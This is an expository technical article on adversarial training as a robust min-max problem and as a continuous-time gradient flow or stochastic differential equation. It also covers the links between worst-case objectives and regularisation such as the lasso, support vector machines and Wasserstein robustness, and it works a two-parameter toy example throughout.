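# Adversarial training as a continuous-time dynamical system, and its relation to robust optimisation

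## Adversarial training, robust optimisation and training as a flow

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs that an attacker has altered, within set limits, to raise the model's error. It aims to produce models that remain accurate when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way often become inaccurate under such changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classified 99.2% of a set of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack on the images. During training, the attacker is a subroutine that searches for a harmful change to each example. Another subroutine, the learner, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed example.

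The wider theory behind adversarial training is robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with choosing the decision with the best worst-case outcome over a set of possible circumstances. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on worst-case decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. Training is also a process in time. When a learner takes many small steps, its parameters follow a nearly smooth curve that a differential equation can describe.

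The robust optimisation problem specifies what to minimise but not how. The training algorithm is the sequence of operations that a computer carries out to try to solve it. The differential equation models the path that the parameters take while the algorithm runs. A result about the problem's solution may not hold for the algorithm's output, and a result about the equation may not hold for either, so applying a result from one to another requires a separate argument.

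### The robust problem

Write θ for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for the correct answer. The loss ℓ(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. To bring in an attacker, fix a set Δ of perturbations δ that may be added to the input. This is the uncertainty set. The usual choice is every δ whose norm, or size, is at most ε, and ε is then the perturbation budget. Under the maximum norm each pixel of an image may change by up to ε; under the Euclidean norm the budget limits the total length of the change. The robust risk is the average, over the data, of the largest loss within reach:

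R(θ) = E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The robust problem is to find the θ that minimises R(θ). Mądry and colleagues made this min-max formula central to the field. The attacker solves the inner problem, maximising over δ, and the learner solves the outer problem, minimising over θ. The order matters because the learner commits to θ first, and the attacker then picks δ with full knowledge of θ.

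The maximum is also taken inside the average, so every example gets its own perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) presents the objective for N training examples both as an average of N separate maxima and as a single joint maximum over all N perturbations. The two are equivalent because each perturbation appears only in its own term of the sum.

A robust risk near zero amounts to a guarantee, since no perturbation in Δ can then do much damage. The guarantee covers Δ and nothing outside it. For a neural network, though, nobody has a formula for the inner maximum, which is why so much of the theory retreats to linear models. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, gives the standard reduction. If the model's prediction depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights θ, then a perturbation of Euclidean length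 at most ε can shift that sum by any amount between −ε‖θ‖ and +ε‖θ‖, and by no other amount. A search over thousands of input dimensions becomes a search over one number, and if the loss is convex in the sum, the worst case lies at one of the two ends. (The appearance of ‖θ‖ is also the first hint that a worst case can sometimes be rewritten as a penalty on the parameters.)

The following example is simple enough for every kind of analysis. The model has a single parameter θ and predicts θx. The two data points (x, y) are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which have the same input but different answers, so no θ fits both. The loss is the squared error (θx − y)², and the attacker may shift each input by any δ with |δ| ≤ ε, where ε < 1.

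Take θ between 0 and 1. At the point (1, 1) the prediction is too low, and the attacker makes it lower by shrinking the input to 1 − ε. At (1, 0) the prediction is too high, and the attacker raises it by stretching the input to 1 + ε. The errors become 1 − θ + εθ and θ + εθ, so

R(θ) = ½[(1 − θ + εθ)² + (θ + εθ)²].

The derivative of R is (2 + 2ε²)θ − (1 − ε), which is zero at

θ = (1 − ε)/(2 + 2ε²).

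With no attacker (ε = 0), the minimiser is 0.5, halfway between the two answers. With ε = 0.5, it is 0.2.

At a budget of 0.5, the robust risk is 0.45 at the robust solution, θ = 0.2, and 0.5625 at the ordinary solution, θ = 0.5. The ordinary solution therefore does worse under this attack than θ = 0, where the model's output does not depend on its input and the robust risk is 0.5. On unaltered data, the robust solution has a higher average loss than the ordinary one, 0.34 against 0.25.

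### The algorithm

The inner maximum has no formula for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation. PGD adversarial training works as follows.

1. Draw a mini-batch, which is a small random sample of the training data.
2. For each example in the mini-batch, choose a random starting perturbation δ inside Δ.
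3. Hold θ fixed and repeat K times: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, move δ by a step of size α along the sign of that gradient, and, if δ has left Δ, replace it by the nearest point of Δ. In symbols, δ ← Π[δ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x + δ, y))], where Π is the projection back into Δ.
4. Hold every δ fixed and compute the gradient, with respect to θ, of the average loss on the altered inputs x + δ.
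5. Move θ by a step of size η against that gradient, throw the perturbations away, and return to line 1.

Lines 2 and 3 are an attempt to solve the inner problem, and lines 4 and 5 take a single step on the outer one. The attack performs gradient ascent on the loss, but its name includes "descent" because this is the same as gradient descent on the negative loss. Each inner step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so a seven-step attack makes training take roughly eight times as much compute.

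Mądry and colleagues used a seven-step attack for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each step moved a pixel by 2 brightness levels out of 255, with a budget of 8. For handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the uncertainty set. After adversarial training, their larger CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step attack, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

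How well line 3 solves the inner problem has to be tested empirically. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They granted that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist that gradient methods do not find. Solving the inner problem poorly can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. When they trained the large network against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one step of full size ε, its accuracy was 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

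*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two losses. The robust loss is the average loss under the strongest attack in Δ. The surrogate loss is the average loss under the attack the program runs, and it can never exceed the robust loss. Training uses only the surrogate loss.

In the two-point example with a budget of 0.5, an attacker that starts from δ = 0 and takes steps of 0.1 reaches the edge of the set in five steps. If it stops after two, the learner faces shifts of only 0.2 and settles at θ = 0.385, the minimiser the formula gives for ε = 0.2. The program reports a loss of 0.346 there, but the true robust risk is 0.493, and the training record would not show this discrepancy. A robust risk of 0.45 was attainable.

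Small choices in the listing can change which problem the algorithm addresses. Gu, Guo and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Gradient Descent*, state the robust problem with one perturbation per example, but their version of line 3 keeps a single δ for the whole mini-batch and moves it along the average input gradient. If the two points of the example form one mini-batch, the attacker can no longer make its best move, which is to shrink one input while stretching the other. The θ with the lowest worst-case loss then stays at 0.5, the same as without an attack, for every budget below 1.

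### Why the learner may treat the attack as fixed

In line 4, the learner differentiates as though δ were a constant, even though δ depends on θ because the attacker computed it for the current model. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 justifies this.

Suppose Δ is compact (closed and bounded), and suppose a function g(θ, δ) is differentiable in θ for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously in θ and δ together. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over δ in Δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and that slope is the largest value of h · ∇g(θ, δ) among the perturbations δ that attain the maximum, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If only one perturbation δ̂ attains it, φ is differentiable at θ and

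∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ̂).

In adversarial training, g is the loss on one example, φ is the worst-case loss on that example, and δ̂ is the attacker's best response. The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input.

With δ̂ held fixed, φ and g(·, δ̂) are equal at the current θ. At any other θ, φ is at least as large, because it is a maximum over a set that includes δ̂. Their difference therefore has a minimum at the current θ, so its gradient is zero there and the two gradients agree. The attacker does readjust when θ moves, but this affects the loss only at second order. The programmer therefore does not need to differentiate through the K steps of the attack, which saves a lot of computation.

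The two-point example confirms this. At θ = 0.1 with ε = 0.5, the attacker sets the inputs to 0.5 and 1.5. With those inputs held fixed, the squared errors have derivatives −0.95 and 0.45, which average to −0.25. The formula above gives the same derivative for R, 2.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.25.

The last part of the theorem fails at θ = 0, because the model multiplies its input by zero, so no perturbation changes the output and every δ is a maximiser. Sabelli starts training away from zero for this reason. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) includes a result that still applies when the loss is convex in θ. The subgradients of φ, meaning the slopes of the lines that touch its graph from below, are then exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at all the maximisers. In the example with ε = 0.5, they fill the interval from −1.5 to −0.5. All of them are negative, so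 descent moves from zero towards positive θ whichever subgradient the program uses.

Real networks depart further from the theorem's assumptions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that common network components have kinks and that PGD finds only approximate maximisers, and they relied on the observed fall in the training loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise says that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack but that the method works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, however, warns that a clearly suboptimal attack can give the learner a misleading direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that even an optimal attack can do so.

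### From steps to a flow

Assume now that the attack is exact, and that the learner uses all the data at every step. Line 5 is then gradient descent on the robust risk,

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇R(θₖ),

and moving θₖ to the left and dividing by η gives

(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η = −∇R(θₖ).

Count time so that each step lasts η, which puts step k at time t = kη. The left-hand side is then a change in position divided by the time it took. As η goes to zero it becomes a derivative, and the algorithm becomes the differential equation

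dθ/dt = −∇R(θ),

which is the gradient flow of R. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, make this passage for ordinary linear regression and note that it also runs in reverse. Gradient descent is the forward Euler method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving the flow. They also bound the gap between the two. For small enough steps, the distance between descent and flow over a fixed stretch of time is at most proportional to the step size, with a factor that grows exponentially in the length of the stretch.

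The point of the exchange is that differential equations are often easier to solve than recursions. Start the two-point example at θ = 0. Without an attacker the flow is dθ/dt = 1 − 2θ, with solution

θ(t) = 0.5(1 − e^(−2t)).

With an attacker of budget 0.5 it is dθ/dt = 0.5 − 2.5θ, with solution

θ(t) = 0.2(1 − e^(−2.5t)).

Both paths stay between 0 and 1, where the formula for R holds. Besides moving the limit, the attack halves the learner's initial speed, from 1 to 0.5, and raises the rate at which the remaining distance shrinks, so the learner covers half the way to its limit in 0.28 units of time instead of 0.35. The parameter θ = 0.2 and the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 form a saddle point, because the learner cannot do better against those inputs and the attacker cannot do better against that θ.

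This example is easy because the attacker's best response stays the same along the whole path, so the attacked flow is ordinary regression on the points (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 0). In a network, the best response shifts as the parameters move, and an inexact attack may jump from one perturbation to another. Gao and colleagues point out that the surrogate loss need not be continuous in the parameters. Line 4 still produces a direction, but with an inexact attack that direction need not be the gradient of the surrogate or of the robust risk, and an equation built from it need not be a gradient flow. The equation for a dynamical model of adversarial training depends on how strong the attacker is assumed to be, how fast it moves compared with the learner, and whether the model keeps the randomness of the mini-batches.

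In dynamical systems, a resting point is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes this from robustness, which concerns a model's predictions when its inputs change, and notes that a stable system can still be vulnerable to attack. The unattacked flow is an example. It converges to 0.5 from every starting point, so 0.5 is stable, but under attack the model with that parameter did worse than one that ignores the input.

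The flow also approximates gradient descent well only when the steps are small. Ten steps of 0.1 take attacked gradient descent to 0.1887, while the flow at time 1 has reached 0.1836. A hundred steps of 0.01 take it to 0.1841, which makes the error ten times smaller. Large steps can cause overshooting and divergence, which neither flow shows. Gradient descent on a quadratic converges only when its step is below 2 divided by the curvature (the second derivative). The curvature is 2 without the attacker and 2.5 with it, so the step must be below 1 for ordinary training and below 0.8 for adversarial training. At a step of 0.9, ordinary training overshoots but settles at 0.5, while adversarial training diverges.

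Deep networks do train near that limit. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) describes how, for much of training, the largest curvature of the loss hovers around 2/η and the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction. The resulting path is too rough for the gradient flow of the loss to follow. As η goes to zero, the threshold 2/η goes to infinity, so the limit that produces the gradient flow also removes this behaviour. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues proposed the central flow as a replacement, which confines the gradient flow to the region where the curvature stays below 2/η. In their experiments, it closely tracked the averaged path across many networks and data sets. Berthier derives the central flow for losses with a steep-sided valley, using a formal expansion without a proof of convergence. The derivation covers gradient descent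 on a fixed loss, without an attacker.

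## When a worst-case objective equals a penalty

Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, either on the size of the parameters or on how strongly the model responds to its input. Two standard examples for linear regression are ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared parameters, and the lasso, which penalises the sum of their absolute values and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. For some models, the attacker's inner maximum equals the ordinary loss plus an explicit penalty of this kind, so the learner can minimise the robust risk without running an attack.

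Claims that robustness "is" regularisation vary in strength. The worst-case objective and the penalised loss may be equal at every θ, they may share only their minimisers after the penalty weight is retuned, or the penalised loss may be only an upper bound on the worst case.

### Linear models and the dual norm

When a linear model predicts θ·x, a perturbation δ moves the prediction by θ·δ. The most it can move per unit of budget is the dual norm of θ:

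‖θ‖* = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of θ·δ.

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the maximum norm is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute values, because the best attack moves every input by the full budget in the direction of its weight's sign.

Write r = θ·x − y for the error on one example. Under squared loss the attacker pushes the prediction further from the answer, which makes the worst case (|r| + ε‖θ‖*)². Expanding the square and averaging over the data gives

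R(θ) = E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖* E|r| + ε²‖θ‖*².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) starts from this formula and extends it to other convex losses. The formula's first term is the ordinary risk. The other two look like a penalty on θ, but the middle one contains E|r|, the average absolute error, which changes with θ. Adversarial training therefore penalises large parameters more heavily when the model fits the data badly.

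In the two-point example the absolute errors are 1 − θ and θ, so their average is ½ for every θ between 0 and 1. On that interval the robust risk is the ordinary risk plus

εθ + ε²θ²,

a lasso penalty and a ridge penalty added together. At θ = 0.2 with a budget of 0.5, the three parts are 0.34, 0.10 and 0.01, which sum to the 0.45 found earlier. Above θ = 1 both predictions are too high, the average error is θ − ½, and the penalty has a different formula.

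When the loss is absolute error, the worst-case loss on each example is |r| + ε‖θ‖*, so the robust risk is E|r| + ε‖θ‖* for every θ and any data. In the two-point example, every θ from 0 to 1 has the same average absolute error, so any positive ε makes θ = 0 the only minimiser.

### Robust least squares and the lasso

The older equivalences concern an attacker that alters all the training inputs at once. Let X be the matrix of inputs, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let y be the vector of answers. The attacker adds a matrix Δ to X, and the learner chooses θ to minimise the largest possible Euclidean length of the error vector, ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖₂.

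*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) credits El Ghaoui and Lebret with discovering the link. They let the attacker choose any Δ with Frobenius norm at most λ. The worst case is then ‖y − Xθ‖₂ + λ‖θ‖₂.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave each column its own limit, so that the attacker may change column j by a vector δⱼ of length at most cⱼ. They proved that the worst case equals

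‖y − Xθ‖₂ + Σ cⱼ|θⱼ|.

The attack changes the error vector by Σ θⱼδⱼ, which has length at most Σ cⱼ|θⱼ|, so the worst case cannot exceed the formula. The attacker reaches this bound by pointing every δⱼ along the current error vector, with whichever sign makes that vector longer.

When the limits are equal, this objective is the lasso's, except that the lasso squares the error length. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the theorem that for every penalty weight in one form, some penalty weight in the other gives the same minimisers. Xu and colleagues use the worst-case objective to explain why the lasso sets some feature weights to zero. In their account, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it stays relevant under every perturbation the attacker could make.

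Adversarial training limits the rows of Δ instead, since each example has its own budget. Ribeiro and colleagues show that robust regression with row limits has the same minimisers as adversarial training, while column limits give the unsquared lasso. The two-point example has a single column, and an attacker that can change this column by a length of ε√2 can shift both inputs by ε. At ε = 0.5, the robust solution against this attacker is θ = 0.211, compared with 0.2 for adversarial training. The two attackers do equal damage at θ = 0.5, where the two examples have equal errors. At other values of θ, the column attacker does more damage because it can use most of its budget on the example with the larger error.

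### Where exact equality fails

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression*, identified which combinations of loss and uncertainty set give an exact penalty, meaning that the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a function of θ alone, for every θ and every error vector. If g measures the size of the error vector and h is the desired penalty, the set of all matrices Δ that satisfy g(Δθ) ≤ λh(θ) at every θ always works. The proof again chooses an attack that aligns Δθ with the error vector.

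For more natural sets, the worst-case objective equals a penalty only with some losses. The loss in the table is the ℓp norm of the error vector, which is the total absolute error for ℓ₁, the Euclidean length for ℓ₂, and the largest absolute error for ℓ∞. The table applies when there are at least two examples.

| What the attacker's budget limits | Penalty, up to a constant | Exact for |
|---|---|---|
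| ℓq norm of all entries of Δ | dual norm of θ | p = 1, q or ∞ |
| ℓq norm of the singular values of Δ | Euclidean norm of θ | p = 1, 2 or ∞ |
| ℓq norm of each row of Δ | dual norm of θ | p = 1 or ∞ |

The last row gives the uncertainty set of adversarial training, and that row does not include least squares (p = 2). For least squares with this uncertainty set, no penalty on θ alone can reproduce the robust objective. This is the same obstacle that the factor E|r| posed above.

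Penalties still bound the worst case from above and below, but the bounds can be far apart. With m examples, Euclidean error and a maximum-norm attack of size λ, the worst-case loss lies between the ordinary loss plus λ‖θ‖₁ and the ordinary loss plus √m·λ‖θ‖₁. For a million examples, the penalty weight in the upper bound is a thousand times the weight in the lower bound.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver constructed cases in which the robust problem and the penalised problem have no solution in common at any weight. The two-point example can't show this because it has only one parameter, so a lasso penalty of weight 0.6 and a ridge penalty of weight 1.5 both lead to θ = 0.2. With several parameters, each problem's solutions trace out a curve as its budget or weight varies, and the two curves need not meet.

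### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine classifies x by the sign of w·x + b, with labels y of +1 or −1. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), is zero when a point lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary and grows linearly otherwise.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let the attacker perturb all the training points, provided the norms of the perturbations sum to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, then for every w and b the worst-case total hinge loss equals the ordinary total plus c‖w‖*. Minimising this sum gives the usual regularised support vector machine, up to the choice of norm and whether it is squared.

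The proof requires overlapping classes, so that every classifier misclassifies at least one point. The loss on that point is already rising, so the attacker can use the whole budget there and increase the loss by c‖w‖*. Dividing the budget among several points cannot increase the total loss by more. If the classes are separable, a classifier may have zero loss on every point. The attacker then uses up part of the budget before any loss appears, and the penalised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case objective.

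Adversarial training gives each point a separate budget ε, which puts the penalty inside the hinge, so the loss on a point becomes max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*). Points far enough on the correct side add nothing, and m points with positive loss add a total penalty of mε‖w‖*. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too conservative because they allow the worst disturbance to hit every sample at once. That objection is fair if the disturbance is measurement noise. But someone who alters test images one at a time faces no shared limit, so separate budgets describe adversarial examples better.

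### Moving the data distribution

In distributionally robust optimisation the attacker chooses a new data distribution near the observed one. The usual measure of nearness is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of rearranging one distribution into another:

W(P, Q) = min over Π of E[d(z, z′)], with (z, z′) drawn from Π.

Here z is an input together with its answer, d(z, z′) is the cost of moving a unit of probability from z to z′, and Π ranges over transport plans, which are the joint distributions with marginals P and Q. Each plan specifies how much probability moves from each z to each z′. The learner minimises the largest expected loss over all Q within distance ρ of the training data.

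Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues solved this problem for linear regression with a convex loss L of the error, where L has a finite steepest slope lip(L) and the data may lie anywhere in the space. The worst case is the average training loss plus ρ·lip(L)·‖(θ, −1)‖*. The −1 appears because the attacker may change the answers as well as the inputs. If the attacker cannot change the answers, the penalty becomes the familiar norm penalty, ρ·lip(L)·‖θ‖*. They found this assumption counterintuitive because it implies that new data can contain only answers that already occurred in training.

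The worst distributions are very different from the output of a PGD attack. One sequence of distributions approaches the maximum by moving a shrinking fraction of a single training example's probability mass ever further away. Under squared error, this makes the worst case infinite for any nonzero θ because the slope of the loss is unbounded, so the theorem excludes squared error.

Adversarial training fits the framework with a different cost. *Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Optimal Transport* (García Trillos, 2023) sets the cost to zero for moves of up to ε and to infinity for longer ones, and forbids changes to the label. The distributional problem then becomes the robust risk with budget ε.

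For a nonlinear model, the Lipschitz constant of the loss (its steepest slope anywhere in the data space) replaces the parameter norm. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that the worst case exceeds the ordinary risk by at most ρ times this constant. The bound is exact if, for example, the loss keeps increasing at its steepest rate over arbitrarily long distances. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) proves such equalities for piecewise linear regression losses. A neural network's loss may be steepest far from any data, and the bound can then be of little use for judging the effect of small changes to real inputs.

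### Nonlinear models: a penalty on the gradient

For a small budget, one can replace the loss by its linear approximation around each input:

ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y).

The attacker's problem is then the linear one again, with the input gradient in place of θ. Its maximum is ε‖∇ₓℓ‖*, and averaging over the data gives

R(θ) ≈ E[ℓ] + ε·E‖∇ₓℓ‖*.

Under the maximum norm, the optimal perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient, which is the one-step FGSM attack, and the penalty is the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient. This penalty comes from the perturbation budget alone, whatever the training algorithm. Finite training steps add a separate penalty on the squared gradient, and analyses of very deep networks give other penalties.

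In *Robust neural ODEs*, Wöhrer writes the neglected part as ε² times a remainder that depends on the input, the parameters and the direction of the attack. For a twice-differentiable loss, the remainder is half the curvature of the loss along that direction at some point between x and x + δ. The penalty is therefore accurate where the gradient changes little within the uncertainty set.

In the two-point example, the average size of the input gradient is θ, so the first-order penalty is εθ and omits a term of exactly ε²θ². At a budget of 0.5, omitting this term moves the solution from 0.2 to 0.25 and raises the true robust risk only from 0.45 to 0.453.

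In *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) consider the linear approximation of a neural network's loss very inaccurate, because the loss is usually highly nonlinear. They instead linearise the network's outputs and leave the loss function unchanged. This method matched the best existing ones when the perturbation budget was small.

Wöhrer trained a digit classifier with the gradient penalty. Against a one-step attack with ε = 0.1, its accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 39.5% after standard training. With ε = 0.3, accuracy was 59.5% with the penalty and 3.2% without it. But the one-step attack uses the same linear approximation as the penalty, so this is a lenient test, and a network that does well on it can still fail against PGD.

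The approximation also fails when a model fits its training data perfectly. Under squared loss, the input gradient is zero wherever the error is zero, so the first-order penalty vanishes for every such model. The exact robust risk of a linear model is then ε²‖θ‖*², which is the term that the approximation drops.

### Budgets too small to prevent a perfect fit

A linear model with more parameters than examples usually has infinitely many perfect fits, called interpolators. By the formula just given, the interpolator with the smallest dual norm has the lowest robust risk of them. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) proved in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that, for small attack budgets, it also has the lowest robust risk among all linear models, including those that don't fit the data perfectly.

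The later paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives the exact threshold. With n examples whose inputs are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator is optimal if and only if

0 < ε ≤ 1/(n · max|αᵢ|),

where α maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. The number |αᵢ| measures how fast the smallest norm can fall if the model misses answer i. Call that smallest norm M. To first order, an error of size s on example i raises the robust risk by 2εMs/n and, through the smaller norm, lowers it by up to 2ε²M|αᵢ|s. Missing the answer pays off only when ε|αᵢ| exceeds 1/n.

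Ridge and the lasso have no such threshold. A small error s adds only s²/n to their loss but reduces the penalty in proportion to s, so with any positive penalty weight the best fit has some error. They approach interpolation only as the weight goes to zero, whereas adversarial training switches to it abruptly at the threshold. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the training error collapsed at the predicted budget. They confirmed the transition in four other settings, including the prediction of a wheat trait from genes.

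An interpolating model also fits the noise in the answers. For maximum-norm attacks, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the prediction error once the budget is large enough, and with random noise and many examples the required budget lies above the interpolation threshold. This required budget does not depend on the size of the noise, whereas the corresponding weight for the lasso must grow in proportion to it. The difference probably arises because the factor E|r| in the robust-risk formula grows with the noise and so adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically.

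Above the threshold, adversarial training often behaves like an ordinary penalty. In data on 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the coefficients under maximum-norm attacks followed almost the same paths as the lasso's. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the two methods agree exactly, for some lasso weight, when all answers are positive, the inputs average zero, and θ is small enough that no prediction exceeds its answer. Under those conditions E|r| equals the average answer, so it stays constant as θ changes, as in the two-point example.

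The solution is exactly zero once the budget ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, which is 1 in the two-point example. Ridge regression shrinks the parameters towards zero as the penalty weight grows, but they do not normally reach it.

### What equality leaves open

If a robust risk and a penalised loss agree at every θ, they have the same gradient flow, provided the attack is exact. If they share only their minimisers, the flows may take different paths at different speeds.

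Consider a single example with an input x of Euclidean length 1 and the answer 1. For Euclidean attacks the interpolation threshold is 1, so at a budget of 0.5 the robust solution is the minimum-norm interpolator, θ = x. Ordinary gradient flow from zero approaches the same point. Both flows move along θ = αx, and they have the solutions

ordinary: α(t) = 1 − e^(−2t)

adversarial: α(t) = 2(1 − e^(−t/2)), until α reaches 1.

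The adversarial flow starts at half the speed of the ordinary flow, but it reaches α = 1 at time 1.39 and stops there because the robust risk has a kink at that point. By then the ordinary flow has covered 94% of the distance, and it approaches α = 1 without reaching it in finite time. If both are stopped at time 0.5, α is 0.63 after ordinary training and 0.44 after adversarial training, so early stopping produces different models even though both flows converge to the same one.

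The objective may also have several minimisers. For example, if the input is (1, 1), the answer is 1, and a maximum-norm attacker has a budget of 0.5, then every pair of nonnegative weights that sums to 1 has the lowest possible robust risk, 0.25. The adversarial flow raises both weights at the same rate until their sum is 1. From (0, 0) it ends at (0.5, 0.5), and from (0.5, 0) it ends at (0.75, 0.25).

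## Training with small steps as a stochastic differential equation

The flows so far assumed an exact attack and a learner that uses all the data at every step. Real training uses random mini-batches and stops the attack after K steps. Gu and colleagues keep both features. They approximate adversarial training by a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a differential equation with a noise term, and compare it with the SDE for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is ordinary training on random mini-batches. (Sabelli also arrives at an SDE, but by letting the number of parameters grow.)

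### One training step, expanded

The algorithm that Gu and colleagues analyse differs from the one Mądry and colleagues used. The attack starts from δ = 0 and follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. It takes steps of the same size η as the learner and, as described earlier, shares one perturbation across the mini-batch. No projection keeps δ inside an uncertainty set. Instead, the attacker maximises

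ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) − λΨ(δ),

where Ψ is a convex function, such as ‖δ‖², that is smallest at zero and has zero gradient there. The number λ sets how heavily large perturbations count against the attacker.

Let u be the average input gradient over the B examples of a mini-batch, computed at the current θ before any attack. The first attack step moves δ from 0 to ηu. At that point the input gradient differs from u by an amount of order η, and the gradient of Ψ is also of order η. The second step therefore adds another ηu, with an error of order η². After K steps,

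δ = Kηu + O(η²).

The learner now computes its gradient at the shifted inputs. Let ℓ̄ be the average loss on the mini-batch and M the matrix of its mixed derivatives in θ and x, which describes how the parameter gradient changes when the inputs shift. A Taylor expansion gives

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇ℓ̄(θₖ) − Kη²Mu + O(η³).

The product Mu is half the gradient of ‖u‖² with respect to θ. To this order, a K-step attack followed by a training step is therefore the same as one ordinary step on the sum of the mini-batch loss and (Kη/2)‖u‖².

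The penalty λΨ does not appear in the equation, so any λ and any smooth Ψ lead to the same result. Near zero, the penalty's gradient is so small that it changes δ only at order η² and θ only at order η³, and the expansion omits both changes.

### Matching the mean and the spread

The mini-batch makes each step random. Gu and colleagues look for an SDE whose solution, over a time η, has the same mean change and second moments as one training step.

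Write f(θ) for the average loss on unaltered data, m(θ) for the average input gradient, and V(θ) for the average squared distance of the individual input gradients from m. Because u is the mean of B independent gradients, the average of ‖u‖² is ‖m‖² + V/B. The mean training step is then

E[θₖ₊₁ − θₖ] = −η∇f − (Kη²/2)∇(‖m‖² + V/B) + O(η³).

The covariance of the step is η²Σ/B to the same order, where Σ(θ) is the covariance of the parameter gradients of single examples.

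An SDE has a drift, which gives the average velocity, and a noise coefficient, which multiplies the increments of a Brownian motion W. Those increments are independent and normally distributed, with a variance equal to the time elapsed. If one collects the terms that Gu and colleagues derive and drops those of higher order, their equation becomes

dΘ = −∇F(Θ) dt + √(η/B) · Σ(Θ)^(1/2) dW,

F = f + (Kη/2)(‖m‖² + V/B) + (η/4)‖∇f‖².

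The last term of F corrects for the difference between gradient descent and the plain gradient flow, and is unrelated to the attack. On a quadratic loss with curvature c, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. The flow multiplies it by e^(−ηc), which is slightly larger, so it approaches the minimum more slowly, and the extra term speeds it up. With K = 0, only f and this term remain, and the equation is the one that Li, Tai and E (2018) proved for SGD in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*.

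### The squared-gradient penalty

Gu and colleagues interpret the SDE as an approximate gradient flow. In this interpretation, SGD lowers only the expected loss, while adversarial training also lowers E‖∇ₓℓ‖², the average squared sensitivity of the loss to its input. They suggest that this is why adversarial training produces more robust models.

This reading is right for mini-batches of one example, because ‖m‖² + V then equals E‖∇ₓℓ‖², but only partly right for larger batches. With B = 10, a tenth of the penalty's weight falls on E‖∇ₓℓ‖² and nine tenths on ‖m‖², the squared length of the average gradient, because the examples in a batch share one perturbation. The average can be zero even when the loss on every example is very sensitive to its input, since gradients that point in opposite directions cancel.

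The same expansion works if each example gets its own perturbation, as the robust problem requires. The attack on example j is then Kη∇ₓℓⱼ, to first order, and the learner takes an ordinary step on ℓⱼ + (Kη/2)‖∇ₓℓⱼ‖². Averaging over the data gives

F = f + (Kη/2)E‖∇ₓℓ‖² + (η/4)‖∇f‖²

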